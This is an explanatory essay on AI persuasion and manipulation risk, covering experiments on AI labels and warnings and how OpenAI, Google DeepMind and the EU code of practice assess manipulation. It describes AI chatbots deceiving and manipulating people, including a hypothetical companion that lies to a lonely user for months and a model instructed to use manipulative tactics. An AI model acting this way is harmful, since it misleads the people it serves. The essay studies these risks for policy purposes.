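If hiding that an AI wrote a message made it much more persuasive, revealing this should remove much of the effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 scale points on average. The difference between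 the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

Earlier findings were less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI rather than human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so the change in opinion that Gallegos and colleagues measured is better evidence.

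### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings have worked better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026 preprint) describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with an AI, some participants read a general warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 45.9% (interval 33% to 58%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

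The size of the benefit is less certain than that interval implies. Pooled across all the warnings, the reduction was 2.1 scale points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The methods give different results because the shift without a warning varied widely between topics, and each method weights the topics differently. DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% reduction, from a warning about political bias, is close to the lower figure. Some participants may also have reported smaller changes after a warning to avoid looking gullible.

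A warning about one-sided arguments might work where an AI label fails, because it gives readers a reason to ask what the chatbot has left out. Knowing that an AI wrote a message gives them little reason to doubt a plausible fact in it. In a chat, people usually know already that they are talking with an AI, so a label would add no information.

Gallegos and colleagues tested static messages about little-known policies in 2024, while Orchinik and Rand tested conversations, mostly about contested issues, with newer models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) avoids most of these differences by testing an EU-style AI label and a disclosure of persuasive intent in one experiment, with 1,500 people in the UK and the same chatbot throughout. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion, which supports the view that people need to know a chatbot's purpose more than they need to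 know that it is an AI.

The bookshop result may not contradict this, even though customers received both a warning and labels. A simple interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1, so the disclosure could have removed up to 30% of the promotion's effect. The label also told customers that someone had paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot would talk down the others. Customers had less reason to resist, too, because a sponsored novel can still be good.

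Warnings can weaken honest persuasion too. A warning that halved both effects of GPT-4o without safeguards in the conspiracy experiments would prevent 6.8 points of movement towards a theory and 6.1 points away. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, whereas people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

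### Combinations that trials can hardly test

Early writers feared a trusted AI companion that lies to its user for months, hides who funds it and uses what it knows about the user's loneliness. There is some evidence on each of these elements separately, but no ethics board should approve a study that combines them all.

Deception studies normally keep the lie short, limit the harm and explain everything afterwards. Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false claims within the same session. After a year of deception, an explanation cannot take back a vote or repair a broken friendship. Asking for consent first also changes the experiment. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and such people may trust a chatbot less than someone who has confided in it for a year.

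Researchers could test part of the combination on a harmless topic. In a trial comparing companion chatbots with plain assistants, they could have both kinds make either true or false claims about an invented city. This would show whether people check a familiar chatbot's claims less often, but not what happens when the lie concerns a real illness or election.

Nobody can work out the combined effect of trust and lying by multiplying their separate effects. If trust raised persuasion by half and lying also raised it by half, the two together might more than double it, because people who trust a speaker stop checking what they are told. Or the two together might add nothing, because one discovered lie could end the relationship. Any evidence about such cases will probably come from leaked instructions, company records or lawsuits, after the harm has happened and without a control group.

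## What developers and regulators measure

Companies have to decide without trials of the worst cases whether a new model is too manipulative to release. Several publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and the results that would make them hold a model back or add safeguards. A company can reach a different decision if its framework measures minds changed per conversation rather than expected harm across all users.

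### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks that it would track and grade from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it in April 2025. To stay on the list, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
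- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of 2021, including at the same scale or cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

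OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not explain which ones it fails. Persuasion most likely fails the severity criterion, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone and the harm has no obvious dollar value. The argument from cheap scale bears on the "net new" criterion, but the evidence that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements is weak. Whether persuasion meets the last criterion is unclear, because most changes of opinion fade within months but a vote cast in the meantime still counts.

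OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles these risks through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

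The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even among the framework's "research categories". These are risks that don't yet meet the five criteria, but for which OpenAI promises to develop better tests. Uncertainty about how severe a risk is would be a good reason to do that research. OpenAI also promises to publish test results for every tracked category when it releases a major model. Because persuasion isn't a tracked category, OpenAI can leave it out of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, without breaking that promise.

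Cybersecurity is still a tracked category, and a test result there can have immediate consequences. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Under the framework, a model at the critical level needs safeguards even during development, a requirement that no persuasion score would trigger.

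OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

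A good argument for this is that an influence operation's success depends heavily on its accounts and audience, which a laboratory test leaves out. But OpenAI does not say how much evidence from monitoring would make it act. Even when monitoring catches an operator using ChatGPT to write propaganda, it may not show whether anyone believed it.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the current version, published in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and if this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale compared with a world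 without generative AI.

This definition combines the effect on individuals with total harm. It also leaves room for repetition, because it refers to "interactions" in the plural. But the framework considers the size of a deployment mainly at a later stage:

1. Google runs early-warning tests of what the model can do.
2. If the results pass an alert threshold, it assesses how close the model is to the critical level.
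3. If the model has reached that level, Google adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk, partly by how widely it will deploy the model.

A model that does not reach any such level counts as an acceptable risk under the framework. If the effect is small, the assessment could therefore end before anyone multiplies that effect by the number of users. Google's other safety practices still apply, and Google can reconsider a model based on evidence from monitoring.

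The April version also introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the AI policy research group GovAI, Google added a lower level for weapons and another for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. Google added none for manipulation, which it still describes as exploratory. The post welcomes the lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

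When Google introduced the manipulation level, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that measures efficacy (how much the model changes people) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

Counting manipulative tactics and measuring their effect can lead to different conclusions about risk. In the Gemini 3 Pro study's policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used more of these tactics but was no more effective, so a company that counted only tactics would have judged it more dangerous. The published design has no later follow-up, so it cannot measure whether effects last. It also assigns everyone a conversation, so it cannot measure how many people would choose to have one.

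The UK's AI Security Institute has contributed to Hackenburg's experiments. These experiments give companies better estimates of how much influence lasts, but they do not set a level at which a company should hold back a model.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes as voluntary. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

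METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might respond. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based it mainly on the code. The draft defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Influence can therefore be a systemic risk either because it reaches many people or because its target is important, so deceiving one finance minister might be enough. The August 2025 version also listed the number of users among the factors a company should consider when choosing further risks to analyse.

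The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. It also calls for them to consider where current adoption rates are heading when they identify risks. But companies must use the model's capabilities to define the tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Adding estimates of total risk to these tiers is optional.

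The estimates can also be very rough. A company may rate the probability of harm as "unlikely" and its impact as "high" without giving a figure for take-up or retention. The code therefore includes reach in the analysis but does not ensure that reach affects the decision.

For the four mandatory risks, the code does not let companies replace capability tiers with other criteria. OpenAI's governance framework is hard to reconcile with this rule because it has no tier for manipulation. However, OpenAI presents that document as the public summary of its framework under the code, and the full version, which the regulator receives, may contain one. Anthropic's compliance framework, published in December 2025, uses a tiered system to evaluate capabilities, including harmful manipulation.

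| Framework | What would trigger action on manipulation | How reach counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Nothing, because persuasion is not tracked | It doesn't |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Evidence from deployment, with no stated level | Through monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | A substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with expected harm at severe scale | In the definition of harm, then in judging the remaining risk |
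| EU code | A capability tier that the company defines | In estimates of probability and severity |

None of these frameworks has a trigger for AI being more persuasive than humans. AI's lead over debaters and canvassers may help a company judge whether AI adds to a risk, but it would not hold back a release by itself.

### Two systems that a conversation test ranks wrongly

Suppose a company assesses two chatbots. The first, the debater, is a campaign chatbot that openly argues for a policy. The second, the assistant, is a popular general-purpose chatbot whose answers lean slightly towards the same policy. An election takes place one month after the last conversations with them.

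The debater changes the minds of 20 in every 100 people who talk with it. The assistant changes the minds of 0.5 in every 100 people who discuss the policy with it in a month. A test based only on effect per conversation would rate the debater 40 times as dangerous. With a threshold of 5 in 100, the company would restrict the debater and release the assistant.

The population formula reverses the ranking. The table assumes that 40% of the changes persist each month and that the assistant's effect stays the same from month to month over a year.

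| Figure | Debater | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People offered a conversation, or using the system | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share who discuss the policy | 1%, once | 10%, every month |
| People changed in the first month | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| People changed just after the last conversations | 2,000 | 8,300 |
| People still changed on election day | 800 | 3,300 |
| Severe cases, at one per 100,000 people who use the system | 0.1 | 100 |

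The assistant has about four times the debater's effect on election day. Even if repetition added nothing and only the last month's conversations counted, the assistant would have 2,000 people to the debater's 800. But the debater would have the larger effect if just over 4% of people accepted its offer instead of 1%. The ranking depends on the share of people who accept, which the conversation test does not measure.

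The severe cases need a separate row because they may be unrelated to the policy. The debater and the assistant have the same hypothetical rate of severe harm, but the assistant has a thousand times as many users. Adding its 100 severe cases to the 3,300 people who changed their minds would hide the severe cases.

Under Google's framework, the debater might have a large enough effect to prompt a closer look, in which its small deployment would lower its assessed risk. The assistant might never get that closer look, so its large deployment might never raise its assessed risk. Under the EU code, a company could identify the assistant's risk by adding a risk estimate to its tiers, but a company that used capability alone could miss it.

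### The case for a simple capability test

A company can test the debater before release with a small trial. If opinion is evenly divided, a trial with about 100 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 20 people in 100. Detecting the assistant's effect of 0.5 in 100 with the same probability would take about 157,000 people in each group. Few companies would run a trial that large before every release, and a smaller one would probably find no effect even if there was one.

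The number of users is also unknown before release. A model that begins in a small app may later run on a popular phone, and a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. If approval depended on forecasts of reach, companies would have an incentive to underestimate it. A capability test avoids this problem because its result does not depend on how many people use the model.

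The debater and the assistant could even be the same model with different instructions. A test of open persuasion estimates what the model can do when told to persuade. A high score is therefore a good reason to restrict political uses and examine planned deployments more closely. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because the test doesn't measure how many people the model would reach.

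After release, the company can collect the missing figures. Usage records would show how many people discuss a policy and how often they return to it. To measure the effect on opinion, the company could randomly give some users a version it had checked for balance, then survey both groups immediately and a month later. The 314,000 people needed would be about 3% of the assistant's users. Severe cases would need a separate comparison, with an outcome recorded outside the chat.

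The EU code gives outsiders only part of what they need to check such figures. Companies must generally give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, so evaluators could repeat a persuasion test. But the access requirement does not cover usage records, and the code lists support for outside research on a model's effects as only one of several suggested monitoring methods. An evaluator might confirm that the assistant persuades 0.5 people in 100 and still not know how many people discuss politics with it.
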